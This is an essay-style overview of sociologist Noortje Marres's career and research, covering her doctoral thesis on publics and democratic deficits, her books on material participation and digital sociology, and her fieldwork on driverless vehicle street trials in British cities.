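# Noortje Marres: career, books and research on AI in society

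## Who is Noortje Marres, and what did her doctorate argue?

Noortje Marres is a Dutch sociologist and professor in Science, Technology and Society at the University of Warwick's Centre for Interdisciplinary Methodologies. She studies how people become involved in public disputes about technology. Her early case studies were genetically modified food and the World Bank's projects, and more recently she has studied artificial intelligence. Her books include *Material Participation* (2012) and *Digital Sociology* (2017).

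Marres works in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make, use and dispute science and technology. In controversy analysis, one of the field's standard methods, researchers study a technology through the public disputes about it. Marres combines this method with pragmatism, the American philosophy of John Dewey and others. The main idea she takes from pragmatism is that a public is the set of people affected by a problem, so it doesn't exist before the problem does. She calls a problem an issue when existing institutions fail to settle it and the people it affects become involved.

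### Posts and training

The University of Warwick's profile, *Noortje Marres (Professor)*, gives these dates for her posts:

- 2005–2007: University of Amsterdam
- 2007–2009: Goldsmiths, University of London
- 2009–2011: University of Oxford
- 2011–2015: Goldsmiths again, where she directed a research centre and ran a master's programme
- since 2015: Warwick, as research director of the Centre for Interdisciplinary Methodologies (2015–2019) and then its director (2019–2021)

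She has also held visiting posts at the Berlin Social Science Centre (2014), Siegen (2017–18), Leiden (2018–2021), Vienna (2019), St Gallen (2020) and the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales in Paris (2021–22). From 2018 to 2021 she sat on the elected council of the Society for the Social Studies of Science. She also served on the sociology panel of REF2021, the exercise that grades research at British universities.

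Marres took two master's degrees at Amsterdam, in sociology and in the philosophy of science and technology. As a student she also took a course taught by Bruno Latour at the London School of Economics. Latour (1947–2022) worked from 1982 to 2006 at the Center for the Sociology of Innovation of the École des Mines in Paris, where he developed actor-network theory with Michel Callon, John Law and others. In practice the theory is a research method in which the researcher follows a thing from place to place and records how it and the people around it change. Latour's best-known example is Louis Pasteur's anthrax vaccine, which became a working vaccine only as Pasteur carried it back and forth between his laboratory, the farms and the hygienists. Marres used the same method to study political issues.

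She had started this work before her doctorate. In 1999 she was at the Jan van Eyck Academy, a postgraduate art school in Maastricht, working in a team led by the media scholar Richard Rogers. They made a poster of the debate about genetically modified food, with a circle of dots for the websites of organisations that had taken a position and lines for the hyperlinks between them. Latour invited her to show it at an academic conference. In her memoir *Seven moments with Bruno Latour* (2023), Marres recalls him asking what anyone could learn from the links about where each organisation stood. He co-supervised her doctorate with the Dutch philosopher Gerard de Vries.

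In 2002 she spent some months in Paris, where she and Latour went through the disagreement between Dewey and his opponent, the journalist Walter Lippmann, point by point, taking turns speaking as each man. The title of her thesis, *No issue, no public: Democratic deficits after the displacement of politics*, came out of these sessions. The University of Amsterdam awarded her the doctorate for the 175-page thesis on 8 November 2005.

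### What the thesis argues

The "displacement of politics" is the movement of decisions with public consequences from parliaments to places where citizens have no vote. This looks like a loss for democracy because voters can remove a government that builds a bad dam, but not the World Bank officials who finance one.

In the 1980s and 1990s, theorists such as Ulrich Beck, David Held and William Connolly treated this as a crisis of political institutions. Held and Connolly wanted more democratic bodies above the nation state and a livelier global public sphere outside them. In *Tracing the Trajectories of Issues, and their Democratic Deficits, on the Web*, an article from her doctoral years, Marres objected to separating the two. She argued that an issue passes back and forth between officials and outsiders, so anyone who examines only one side will miss what happens to it along the way.

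In *Instituties doen het nooit goed* ("Institutions never get it right"), his 2006 review of the thesis in the Dutch journal *Krisis*, the philosopher Huub Dijstelbloem remarked that Marres treats displacement as a fact more than a worry. According to him, she worries that an issue can go unaddressed because the wrong institution is handling it. His example from the thesis is climate change in the hands of the World Bank. But if displacement is normal, a democratic deficit can no longer be defined as politics having left parliament, so Marres takes another definition from Lippmann and Dewey.

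Lippmann's books *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925) attacked the idea that government carries out the will of the people. He argued that modern society is too complicated for that. Nobody can hold an informed opinion on tariffs, transport and social insurance all at once, so on most questions there is no popular will to carry out. He thought officials should rely on experts. The public should get involved only when officials cannot settle an affair themselves, and then only to support one side.

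Dewey answered in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He accepted much of the diagnosis but wanted to keep public participation, so he redefined the public. People's dealings with one another have consequences for third parties. In his definition, a public consists of all the third parties affected so seriously that somebody ought to address those consequences systematically.

Most readers set Lippmann the realist against Dewey the idealist. Marres thinks that they agree on the point that counts, which is that the public comes in where institutions fail. (Scholars are still arguing over the exchange; Nøhr, dos Reis and Herborth (2025), in *After Post-Truth*, went back to it in the light of post-truth politics.)

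*On the Legitimate Means for Political Action*, a critical paper on the PhilArchive repository, gives a good example of how this works. A state's waste disposal system fails to stop petrochemical companies from dumping waste in the woods. The neighbours notice a smell. Farmers downstream water their crops from the polluted river, and the toxins eventually reach the sea and damage the catch of fishing communities on the other side of the world. All these people belong to one public, although they have never met. They also want different things. The fishers might want a ban on every chemical that harms fish, while the farmers, who perhaps let pesticides run into the same river, only want the pollution upstream to stop. Marres emphasised that a public's members are both strangers and at odds with each other in *Issues spark a public into being* (2005), her chapter in a volume that Latour edited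 with Peter Weibel.

Marres then argues that displacement can be the means by which democracy happens. If an institution is mishandling an issue, the people affected by the issue have to move it to another body that can deal with it, which is itself a displacement. Whether a displacement is democratic depends on its kind. Some open an issue up, so that more of the people it affects can get involved and dispute what the problem is. Others close the issue off, and these are democratic deficits in her sense.

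In *Tracing the Trajectories*, Marres cites a study by Emilie Gomart and Maarten Hajer of a planning proposal for the Hoeksche Waard, a region in the south of the Netherlands. Citizens only really joined the dispute after a group of Rotterdam architects had taken the plan out of the provincial offices and made it the subject of a cultural event. Marres and Rogers found something similar in the controversy over the Narmada dams in India, where non-governmental organisations helped move the issue to forums where it could become political.

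Marres argues against judging democracy instead by whether a decision followed fair procedures or respected people's rights. In her view, nobody can fix the right procedure in advance, because a real issue is one for which the existing procedures have already failed. Ideals such as freedom and self-determination do not help either, since the parties to a dispute are usually fighting over what those words require. That leaves her with an argument about knowledge. An issue is a tangle of commitments that cannot all be met. Officials who try to settle the waste problem without hearing from the fishers have misunderstood it, and so they fail to settle it.

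*The Issues Deserve More Credit* (2007) presents this argument to her own field, science and technology studies (STS). STS researchers had shown that public controversies help to define technical issues and find a place for them in society. Marres pointed out that they had not fully explained why this should count as democracy, and she used the pragmatists' account of publics to explain it. She also drew from Dewey the view, which she called "socio-ontological", that an issue involves how people's lives are actually connected as well as what they say about it.

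Marres and Latour influenced each other for a while. With de Vries, they wrote in 2007 of an "object turn" in political theory, and in *How to Turn Politics Around* (2023) Marres traces how Latour developed his politics of ecology by engaging critically with Dewey. They diverged when Latour, in his book on "modes of existence", defined politics mainly as the work of a spokesperson who forms a group by speaking for it. In her memoir, Marres calls this a disappointment because it put representation back at the centre and pushed material things aside. She also thinks that both she and Latour had paid too little attention to feminist scholars who had long written about the material side of politics.

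### A case: the World Bank's Development Gateway

*Tracing the Trajectories* contains the fullest worked example from these years. Around 2000 the World Bank was building the Development Gateway, a web portal for information about development. In March 2000 a report commissioned by the World Bank Institute advised the Bank to consult NGOs. Bellanet, a Canadian NGO, then hosted the consultation online, and the Education Development Center in Washington published the final report in February 2001. Participants complained that this report left out their main recommendations. From March 2001 critical reviews of the project spread across the web, many questioning whether the portal was independent of the Bank. In August 2001 the Gateway gained its own non-profit foundation.

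Marres studied the dispute in May 2002 with Issue Crawler, a program from the foundation govcom.org. She was a founding member of the foundation, according to the Center for the Humanities' *Noortje Marres*. The program follows the links out from a set of web addresses the user enters and keeps the sites that enough of the others link to. She ran it once from the sites of the Gateway's critics and once from the sites of its partners, and got two networks with almost nothing in common. The World Bank was in the middle of the critics' network but absent from the partners' network, although most of those partners had linked to the Bank before February 2001.

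A few days later, an email arrived complaining that her crawler was clogging the Gateway's website. It was signed "Development Gateway, The World Bank". A fellow researcher had already noticed that many of the foundation's board members were current or former Bank staff. Marres concluded that the foundation's separation from the Bank was public relations.

A signature is weak evidence for that conclusion. It shows that someone at the Gateway still wrote as World Bank staff about nine months after the foundation began, but not who made the decisions. Marres calls her conclusions tentative, and she came to the dispute too late to map how the critics' network had grown.

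But her point about democracy doesn't really depend on the email. Marres followed the issue from the bank's consultation with NGOs to the decisions that came after it, and found that what the NGOs had asked for never reached the decision about who would govern the portal. This break between one stage and the next is what she means by a deficit. Someone who looked at only one part would miss it, because the consultation would seem democratic enough and the NGOs would look like a flourishing civil society. The NGOs were "networking and sharing like mad", she wrote, and it did not get them very far.

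### What critics say, and what she can answer

Nielsen (2009), in *Bruno Latour at the Changing Dynamics of Public Controversies Conference*, reported that many listeners objected to the starting point of a project by Latour, Marres and others, which put issues at the centre of public controversy. Some of them held that online debate forms around networks, especially networks of trust. The Gateway study contains a partial reply. The partners' network consisted entirely of links between organisations' homepages, so it didn't show what the dispute was about. The critics linked to particular reports, campaigns and even a parody of the Bank's website. Links of trust may well explain who talks to whom, but not why they disagree. However, this is only one case, and Marres chose it because it was a dispute.

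Dijstelbloem's objection is more damaging. He called the thesis impressive but asked how anyone can recognise a public that has been wrongly left out, and which institutions would prevent this. Dewey had little to say about institutions beyond a hope for face-to-face local communities. Dijstelbloem found this disappointing, and Marres rightly refused to settle for it in the case of climate change. Yet she wrote little about how national parliaments relate to international forums, about talks between NGOs and the World Bank, or about treaties. Dijstelbloem thought that hearings, consultation rounds, independent advice and court rulings deserved less suspicion, because they are experiments too and some make very complex problems at least partly manageable.

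The Gateway article partly answers the first question by supplying a test: compare what people asked for when they got a hearing with what the institution then did. The test works only afterwards, and it finds only people who had already spoken up. Dijstelbloem was asking about groups that never managed to organise, and they would leave nothing to compare. On the second question, Marres argues in her thesis that institutions need permanent renovation, because better communication between existing bodies will not remove the deficit. It is hard to see how a World Bank official should act on that argument.

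*On the Legitimate Means for Political Action* makes a different criticism. It argues that Marres treats solving issues as the goal of politics and judges everything by whether it serves that goal. She requires that an issue be opened to the public but sets no rule for what people may then do to win, so the strongest party wins. The paper points to the disputes over smoking, acid rain and climate change, in which companies spent large sums to shift attention away from their own responsibility. Those issues were already fully public, and publicity was part of the companies' strategy. On this reading, Dewey did have a rule, which was that democratic ends need democratic means. He set it out in the second half of *The Public and Its Problems*, on community life, which Marres put aside as incompatible with the first half.

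The charge about goals is only half right. Dijstelbloem reports that Marres explicitly warns in the thesis against turning democracy into a problem-solving machine, and that the central task is to involve a public. In a passage towards the end of the thesis, reproduced online as *Issues serve as occasions for public involvement in politics*, she makes involvement the mark of success. In an extract from *Material Participation* reproduced in Carrigan (2019), *The analytical space where 'publics' meet 'problems'*, she sides with the pragmatists against the idea that problems are simply "out there" for an expert to understand correctly. But in the thesis she also defends openness on the ground that only an open process leads to "adequate issue definitions" and to a body capable of acting on them. This argument judges the process by its results, which is in tension with making involvement the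 mark of success.

The charge about means seems to stand. Marres comes closest to addressing it in a short column, *Public (Im)potence* (2006), about how a public can exert force when it is not an identifiable person or group. She argues that its force comes partly from being impossible to trace, because nobody knows who else may support a cause once it circulates in the media. She therefore advises against reducing a public to the "real actors" behind it. She mentions that a campaign team can stage a cheering crowd, but a company that pays for a fake citizens' movement benefits from this reluctance to ask who is behind it. Her study of the Gateway, in which she did ask who was behind the foundation, is a better guide to such cases. But although she exposes a hidden backer there, she doesn't say which kinds of pressure, from a strike to a paid campaign, a public may legitimately use.

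## What did she argue in Material Participation and Digital Sociology?

Both of Marres's main books come from her time at Goldsmiths. According to Leuphana's short biography, *Dr. Noortje Marres*, she directed the Centre for the Study of Invention and Social Process there and convened the master's in Digital Sociology. *Material Participation* (2012) is about how objects involve people in public issues. *Digital Sociology* (2017), which grew out of her lectures for the master's, is about what happens to social research when much of its data comes from online platforms.

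### Taking part through objects

Marres's thesis defined a public as the people affected by an issue, but affected people may do nothing about it. In a passage of *Material Participation* that Carrigan reproduces, she asks how a problem can become relevant to people who are deeply affected by it but have little invested in it. For example, everyone who boils a kettle contributes a little to climate change, but very few of them attend meetings about it. Marres (2012) looks at objects that promise to involve these people, such as smart meters, demonstration eco-homes and gadgets for sustainable living.

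The theory is easiest to follow in *Materials and Devices of the Public* (2011), which Marres and the sociologist Javier Lezaun wrote to introduce a set of case studies. They start from an idea that goes back to Aristotle, that people become citizens by leaving work and the household behind. Women and slaves didn't qualify because they were, in the historian J. G. A. Pocock's words, "too much involved in the world of things". Modern theories of public debate keep a milder version, in which people take part by stepping out of their everyday lives to talk in a forum. Marres and Lezaun argue that people can also take part at home, at work or in a shop, through what they do with the things around them.

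Other scholars had argued that things have political effects, but they usually treated these effects as hidden. Langdon Winner's famous example is the low bridges on Long Island, which he said kept buses, and therefore poorer people, away from the beaches. Latour wrote about car safety belts that make drivers behave without a policeman present. Marres and Lezaun call this view "sub-political". In this view, objects act on people like laws that nobody passed, and nobody notices until a scholar reveals it.

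They don't deny that this happens, but they say objects can also have an openly political role, which people then argue about. Anyone who buys a carbon meter knows what it is for and can dispute whether it does any good. In one of the case studies, by Sarah Whatmore and Catharina Landström, members of a group on flood risk handled maps, photographs and pieces of mouldy carpet together. This helped them question the experts' claims, and the carpet changed what the experts had to answer.

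Marres argues that someone with a smart meter can be more than a consumer who wants a lower bill. The meter shows kilowatts, pounds and carbon emissions side by side, so turning down the heating is at once a technical, a financial and an environmental act. She calls this "co-articulation", a term she takes from Michel Callon's work on the European carbon market. Critics had complained that carbon accounting turns citizens into bookkeepers, while others welcomed it for bringing politics into the home. Marres thinks both can be right, because which side of the act comes first varies from one situation to the next. She doesn't really separate participation from consumption; she only denies that a purchase or a saving rules participation out. It remains unclear in what sense someone who only ever looks at the pounds is taking part in a public issue.

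### The tea light and the carbon diary

Marres (2011), in *The costs of public involvement*, discusses a lamp for people who make tea at the office, which Chris Adams described on his blog in April 2009. The lamp takes data on the British electricity supply from a website and glows green when the grid has spare capacity and red when it doesn't. Demand rises when many people put the kettle on during a popular television programme, so when the lamp is red, the tea drinker should wait a little.

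Marres describes this as taking a routine apart and putting it back together. The lamp draws attention to things that a tea drinker normally ignores, such as the time of day and the emissions from power stations. The tea drinker then makes tea as before, except that they first glance at the lamp and sometimes wait a short while. Marres calls this "the change of no change", adapting a phrase of Donna Haraway's.

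Marres is suspicious of how easy green devices make it to act on climate change. John Locke defended representative government partly by arguing that ordinary people are too busy for politics, and the political theorist Carole Pateman objected that this splits the public into professionals who do politics and everyone else. Makers of household appliances later promised housewives less work, but the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan found that appliances often created more. Washing machines, for instance, led to more washing, and the promise of saved labour helped to hide the extra work. Marres asks whether green devices do the same by shifting the work of dealing with climate change onto households.

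Her most extreme case is a trial that the Royal Society of Arts ran with BP. When subscribers to the society's online carbon-trading platform used a loyalty card at a BP petrol station, the system could deduct carbon units from their accounts. The project leader told Marres that participants "didn't even need to know" that they were taking part. This is an awkward case for the theory, since a device that works without its users noticing is just what Marres and Lezaun call sub-political. (The subscribers had at least signed up to the platform, and most of them were enthusiasts.)

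Other people used carbon accounting in the opposite way, to show how much work was involved. On a blog called *The Greening of Hedgerley Wood*, a family posted the £13,071 bill for a ground heat pump, with a photograph of men digging trenches across the garden. In London, members of the Hackney-Islington Carbon Rationing Action Group worked out their carbon footprints every month from train tickets and energy bills. One lived off-grid on a boat, which was very cold in winter, and had to go to the library to use the internet. Another was a gardener who couldn't give up her car because she had to move bags of soil.

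The group also debated whether members who paid for a green electricity tariff deserved a discount on their footprint. They decided on 10% at most, because they thought the energy companies weren't doing enough. The group's coordinator, John Ackers, admitted to Marres that the record-keeping was a nuisance, but he asked why government and industry couldn't live on a carbon budget if ordinary people could do it without any resources.

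Marres sums up this second approach as "the more invested, the more engaged", and she clearly finds it more interesting than the lamp. The bags of soil and the cold boat show that people are often held back by how their lives are arranged, rather than by a lack of concern or understanding. That turns a private chore into an argument about who should bear the burden of environmental change.

Her evidence comes mostly from blogs, promotional material, reports and interviews. It is good evidence of what kind of participation people had in mind when they built or used these devices, but not that the devices worked. Marres calls the lamp a sort of thought experiment, and she doesn't measure whether anybody put off making tea. She also doesn't show that government or industry ever answered Ackers's question.

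### Does this empower anyone?

In a warm endorsement printed by the book's publisher, Palgrave, Latour wrote that before Marres, the pragmatist view of publics had lacked a clear method for following objects.

The philosopher van Oenen (2012), in *Participation as if things mattered*, doubted that material participation empowers people, because its point seemed to be that they can take part without thinking about it. If so, they learn nothing and don't become better at judging or speaking for themselves. He also asked how anyone could tell a valid judgement from an invalid one. Without an answer, he thought, the participant is little more than a part in a feedback loop, which a government or an energy company could attach to any policy it liked. He added that buying the tea light is already a conscious decision.

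This is a strong objection to the lamp and an even stronger one to the petrol station trial. It is much weaker against the carbon rationing group, whose members constantly thought and argued about what they were doing. Van Oenen also seems to misread one line. He quotes the book as saying that devices "suggest a range of simple actions" so that citizens needn't grasp complex issues, and treats this as Marres's own ideal. In her 2011 article, she uses almost the same words to describe how other people see these devices, then argues that environmental engagement is often not doable in practice and that showing this can be the point of the exercise.

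His worry about the feedback loop still seems right for many devices. *Ac-counting for carbon emissions*, a later study that borrows Marres's idea of an "experimental site of material politics", looked at simulated calculations of emissions that a technology had prevented. The calculations attracted public engagement and also helped to spread the technology. Marres's theory can describe such a case, but it gives no rule for telling when engagement has turned into marketing.

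### Mapping an issue with links

Marres's other line of work started earlier, with the maps she and Richard Rogers made. In *Landscaping climate change* (2000), they mapped the climate debate on the web in November 1998. They recorded which organisations linked to which others and compared the terms the organisations used.

In her doctoral research, Marres used Issue Crawler, a program of the Govcom.org foundation that collects the links automatically. Suppose a researcher enters the addresses of ten climate campaigns and asks for sites with at least two links from them. The crawler downloads the campaigns' pages, finds the address in every link and downloads those pages too. A ministry that four of the ten campaigns link to goes on the map, while a local newspaper with only one link is left out.

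Such a map is easy to misread. It depends heavily on the starting addresses, as Marres found in her study of the Development Gateway. A campaign may also link to an oil company to attack it, so a link doesn't show agreement. Comparing terms as well as links gives some idea of what each organisation thinks. Groups without a website don't appear at all, so the method can't help find the unorganised publics that Dijstelbloem worried about.

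*Landscaping climate change* reported that companies, governments and non-profit organisations had distinct styles of linking, and that organisations chose carefully whom to link to. Rogers and Marres concluded from this that a missing link can also be a sign that one organisation doesn't accept another's view of the issue. That is plausible for large organisations that watch each other closely, but a link can also be missing because nobody updated the page, and the map doesn't show which reason applies.

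The maps may also be hard for other people to use. For *Climate Change Assessments, Publics and Digital Traces of Controversy* (2022), Waller and Chilvers showed maps of Twitter data to researchers who work on tree planting and on bioenergy with carbon capture. The researchers had trouble identifying issues in the maps and relating them to their own work. Waller and Chilvers ended by stressing the value of older, qualitative methods.

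### Studying society or studying Google

By the early 2010s, much public debate had moved onto platforms such as Twitter and Facebook, and researchers were increasingly using scraping, in which a program extracts specific information from web pages and puts it in a table. *Scraping the Social?* (Marres and Weltevrede 2012), a draft of an article published in 2013, describes a two-hour class at Goldsmiths where students learned to scrape. The teacher projected a "recipe" on the wall, and the students wrote a small program to extract from Wikipedia a list of all the towns where Occupy protests were then taking place. Students who got stuck could copy the teacher's code.

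Marketing firms, journalists and spammers were using scraping before sociologists took it up, and the data comes in categories that other people chose for their own reasons. Marres and Weltevrede give the example of the Googlescraper, a tool from the Digital Methods Initiative in Amsterdam that sends queries to Google and counts how often words occur in a set of web pages. The counts depend on which pages Google has indexed, so a researcher who finds that a word is common may have learned about public debate or about Google itself.

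Platforms can also restrict what researchers see. At the time, Twitter's interface for programmers gave access to at most 3,200 posts, and the company could change the limit whenever it wanted.

Marres and Weltevrede think researchers can use the ready-made categories instead of only apologising for them. Twitter users, for instance, label their posts with hashtags, which are evidence of how people sort an issue. But Marres and Weltevrede warn against adopting the platform's preference for whatever is newest. They distinguish "live" content, the terms that are current now, from "lively" issues, the topics in which something is happening. This distinction, which they try out on Twitter posts about austerity, matters because thousands of people can repeat a word without the issue changing.

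In *Digital sociology*, Marres (2017) turns these problems into a general argument. People usually call a technology social because it connects users, because it produces data about them, or because of what they do with it. Marres adds that digital technologies make it possible to intervene in social life. One of her examples is Samaritans Radar, an app from a British suicide-prevention charity that scanned Twitter posts for signs that someone might be at risk and alerted the person's followers. The charity soon withdrew it amid criticism over privacy. Marres claims that digital devices take part in the social life they record, since people who know about an app like this may start to write differently, and their friends may treat them differently.

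A sociologist can't simply remove the platform's influence from the data, because the platform helped produce the behaviour. Marres also rejects the opposite conclusion, that society and technology are now so mixed up that it's pointless to ask which one a finding is about. She thinks researchers have to ask this every time, and that the answer depends on the research question, the method and the form of the data.

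That's sensible, but a researcher still needs a way to find the answer. One practical check, which Marres and Weltevrede discuss in *Scraping the Social?*, is to compare the same issue across news sites, blogs and the wider web. If a pattern shows up in all three, it is less likely to be an artefact of one platform. It could still come from something they share, such as a search engine the researcher used for all of them.

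Marres proposes what she and Carolin Gerlitz call "interface methods". Some researchers wanted to move surveys and interviews online, while others wanted new methods that only work on digital media. Marres points out that platforms already have research methods built in, though these methods serve other purposes. A list of trending topics, for example, is a frequency count. She wants sociologists to test and adapt them, adjusting the question, the data and the technique to each other as they go. In her view, this takes more sociological work than looking for patterns in large behavioural datasets, which is how many people define digital social research.

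### How reviewers received Digital Sociology

Brit Ross Winthereik, reviewing the book for an STS journal, liked its "device-aware" sociology and its vivid account of digital technology. She noted that it contains little about how to design or carry out a digital study, but still found it practical, which she credited to how well Marres writes.

Kennedy (2019), in *Book Review*, had more serious doubts. She asked why the book focuses on digital sociology when the important subject is digital society. She and Giles Moss had written about "knowing publics", meaning publics that know about themselves. According to Kennedy, Marres misread this as companies knowing about the public. Marres asks whether sociologists can get to know society in more responsive ways, but Kennedy thinks it matters more whether people can use digital tools to get to know themselves. She also found it odd that Marres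 sets questions of method against ethical and legal questions, since most researchers in the field care about both. She agreed with the book's conclusion that researchers should study the problems of digital research instead of rushing to solve them.

Kennedy's main criticism seems fair, which is a little surprising because Marres had written about a knowing public in Kennedy's sense several years before. That public, the carbon rationing group in Hackney and Islington, collected data about itself, argued over how to count it and used it to make a political point.

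### Experiments with people and not on them

In May 2014 the Goldsmiths centre celebrated its tenth anniversary with a symposium, which led to *Inventing the Social* (2018), a book Marres edited with two colleagues there, the sociologist Michael Guggenheim and the designer and sociologist Alex Wilkie. The editors start from the idea that social research changes what it studies. An opinion poll, for example, can influence the opinions it reports. Sociologists had often used this point to criticise research that claimed only to describe. The editors think this criticism is now out of date, because many organisations openly want to change people's behaviour. Facebook, for example, added an "I voted" button on an election day to see whether it would raise turnout.

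Marres and colleagues object that experiments of this kind treat people as passive material. They want researchers to intervene too, but in ways that let people respond and show something about their situation that they wouldn't otherwise express. They borrow this idea from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who disrupted everyday situations to see what people normally take for granted. They combine it with methods from art and design.

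The two kinds of experiment can be hard to tell apart, since in both a researcher changes a setting to see what people will do. Christian Nold's chapter on aircraft noise around Heathrow airport is the clearest example of what the editors want. Nold built prototype noise monitors with names such as "I make someone responsible" and "I turn noise into numbers", and used them to find out how residents saw the problem. A prototype in Windsor recorded thirteen months of noise, and its data went into a complaint about an aircraft that had strayed off its flight path.

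## How did she come to study AI, and what did she find in street trials?

Marres came to study AI through driverless cars. In 2016, a year after she moved to Warwick, the British government was paying for trials of driverless vehicles in several cities, and engineers at her university were working on the technology. *Beyond the laboratory*, her slides for a later talk, dates her first map of the issues around autonomous driving to that year. She made the map with the Warwick Manufacturing Group, the university's engineering department for industry.

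Driverless vehicles use machine learning to recognise what is around them. Most machine learning runs out of sight, and even experts have trouble examining it. Marres argues in *Beyond the Lab*, a description of her Leverhulme Trust research fellowship, that street trials are an exception because anybody can watch them. She understood "street trial" broadly from the start. The examples in an early talk, *Driverless street trials as experiments in interpretation* (abstract, University of Sussex, 2017), include a road test of a modified Volkswagen diesel.

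### Three cities, 2016–2018

In *Co-existence or displacement* (2020), Marres reports on trials that she and her colleagues visited in Greenwich (London), Milton Keynes and Coventry between February 2016 and November 2018. She compares what the organisers promised with what happened in the street.

The trials' backers had promised a lot. In its 2015 code of practice, the Department for Transport expected manufacturers to test on real roads, because a vehicle has to cope with "many varied situations". Simon Tong, the lead engineer in Greenwich, told the Financial Times that driverless vehicles would "learn how to get along with city transport". UK Autodrive, which ran the trials in Milton Keynes and Coventry, said its most important aim was to find out how self-driving vehicles interact with other road users. An engineer from Jaguar Land Rover, one of the partners, called city traffic "the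 ultimate test" and said that pedestrians were very hard to predict.

In practice, the vehicles often had few people to interact with. In Coventry in November 2017, the organisers imposed a media embargo so that the public would hear about the trial only afterwards. The Coventry Telegraph filmed it anyway. Its video showed vehicles leaving a car park and driving along a fenced-off stretch of road, and one viewer commented that it needed people every ten seconds to stop anyone crossing. There were also embargoes in Milton Keynes in October 2016 and October 2018.

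The Milton Keynes pods ran on footpaths where cyclists weren't allowed, and at several trials pedestrians couldn't use the path either. When Marres came across a pod in October 2018, a marshal asked her to get out of the way. She asked whether the pod wasn't supposed to detect pedestrians. The marshal said this was a public demonstration and notable guests were inside.

The Greenwich trial did more to involve the public. Anyone could walk up to a stop and take a ride, and researchers surveyed pedestrians and collected residents' comments. (Marres and a collaborator tried to sign up in advance and never got a reply.) But the organisers had also given the shuttle its own resurfaced route, with a high blue fence along part of it and cameras monitoring the path. Apparently the shuttle didn't run when there were too many people.

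At Horiba Mira, a test site in Nuneaton, Marres rode in a car that receives a warning when a fire engine approaches. The driver said the car's blind-spot system covered "no bikes, no horses, and no pedestrians". Marres asked how people would make room for the fire engine if they didn't know who else had received the signal. After a few seconds of silence, he said they assumed the warning system would become mandatory for all cars. Marres thought this missed the problem that people on a road have to work out between them who will move.

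Most of the precautions are easy to explain, because the vehicles were prototypes and the government's code required testers to keep the risk as low as practicable. Marres accepts that many of the limits make technical sense. But a trial can't show that a vehicle can share the street with pedestrians if marshals always move them before it reaches them. Her evidence is weaker on what the engineers learned, since she saw the trials only on particular days, some of which were demonstrations for guests.

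### Did the trials test society?

Sociologists already had a criticism that seems to fit these trials, known as the "social deficit" charge. In the 1980s and 1990s, Lucy Suchman, Steve Woolgar and others criticized AI for leaving out social life, and Woolgar wrote that AI research "lacks a social theory". In 1993, Trevor Pinch described something similar in testing, where engineers who wanted machines to work smoothly kept unpredictable users out as far as they could.

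Marres thinks this criticism no longer suffices. It assumes that engineers treat a test as purely technical, but the organisers of these trials had included interaction, experience and public engagement among their aims. A sociologist who repeats the criticism may also overlook what a trial reveals by accident. In Greenwich, for instance, cyclists were horrified when the shuttle took over a riverside bike lane. In nearby Woolwich, a group called the Pedestrian Liberation Front considered a formal complaint about a trial of Ocado's driverless delivery vans. People learned from these trials who has to make way for the machines, although nobody had designed the trials for that purpose. Marres calls this displacement, in contrast to the co-existence the organisers had promised.

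She still concludes that the trials, as designed, tested what the vehicles could do, so that engineers could improve them, and didn't test society. The trials also recorded what people thought of the vehicles, but didn't examine how pedestrians, cyclists and drivers might manage to share a road. Marres would ask everybody, including cyclists, whether they are prepared to share the street and whether they recognise how much other people's lives depend on cars. Here she draws on her thesis, in which the members of a public are tied to the same issue by commitments that exclude each other.

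Ibo van de Poel and his colleagues, whose 2017 book Marres discusses, treat the introduction of a technology as a social experiment. They think its effects on society emerge only gradually, so society has to learn about them by using the technology. They give the example of Autopilot, the driver-assistance system that Tesla released while describing it as experimental. Marres is stricter and counts a trial as a test of society only if somebody has set it up to examine social relations.

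The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Marres accepts that the trials can lead to social experimentation without anyone intending it. But it still matters in practice, because if the test protocol doesn't cover the cyclists who lost their lane, the organisers can report a success without mentioning them.

### The simulator experiment

In 2016 Marres had already tried to build the kind of test she was asking for. The University of Warwick had a new driving simulator, where a real car stands inside a 360-degree screen showing 30 miles of actual roads. Engineers had designed it to test sensors and communication systems. Marres and a group of sociologists, designers and engineers wanted to see if they could use it to study social questions.

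They began by collecting tweets about driverless cars between 10 June and 9 September 2016, and kept the 662 from accounts in and around Coventry, Warwick and Birmingham. They coded these by hand and identified 138 issue terms, including "job creation", "car for the rich" and "mobile living room for shopping". Students then showed maps of the terms to people on campus and in the centre of Coventry. The results were mixed, as people asked about the maps ("why Twitter?") as much as about the issues.

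Next, the group invited social researchers, designers, engineers and policy makers into the simulator and gave them sticky notes and cardboard figures. They had to attach the issues from Twitter to the car, the road on the screen or the figures. One person put a cardboard old lady in the back seat and stuck a note on the window about a dashboard displaying "old lady on board", with the word "stigma". Another put a basket for roadkill on the front of the car. One vehicle engineer said his profession needed help with Coventry's "city-ness".

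Marres presents this as a demonstration that driverless cars in the street can bring out social dynamics such as stigmatisation, which seems too strong. The participants were professionals the group had invited, and the only old lady there was a cardboard figure. The exercise shows that engineers and policy makers will think about stigma when given a reason, which is useful while a design is still open, but it doesn't show how an older passenger would feel about the dashboard.

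### From the street to society at large

Marres published the trial study in a special issue of the *British Journal of Sociology* that she edited with the sociologist David Stark. Their lead essay, *Put to the Test* (2020), argues more broadly that engineers now modify the places where people live to run tests there, so social life itself is being tested.

Marres and Stark contrast this with two older approaches. In the 1980s, sociologists looked for the social element inside technical tests. Donald MacKenzie, for example, studied how missile experts rely on shared conventions when deciding that a test result is sound. The Chicago School of the 1920s instead looked for experiments inside society, such as strangers in a growing city trying out ways to live together. Marres and Stark think neither approach quite covers a street rebuilt as a test site.

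They also want researchers to study both a test's official result and its wider consequences. One of their examples is an English language test for foreign students in Britain. The company that ran it produced a spurious analysis of the results, and the Home Office revoked the visas of tens of thousands of students for alleged cheating.

*Put to the Test* says that many tests are now tests of society, while Marres's own study in the same issue says that the trials in three cities are not. Both can be right if the essay judges tests by their effects and the study judges them by their design. A bigger problem is that the essay defines tests so broadly, including first dates, rehearsals and jam sessions, that it is hard to imagine a society that isn't being tested.

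By 2025, Marres's answer to the question *Do automated vehicle trials test society?* was "a firm no and yes", based mainly on fieldwork in the West Midlands (Marres, 2025). The testbed there covers fifty miles of public road and began with £17.6 million of government money, according to TransportXtra's *Midlands prepares for CAV testbed trials* (2018). The Warwick Manufacturing Group leads it, so Marres was writing about a project of her own university.

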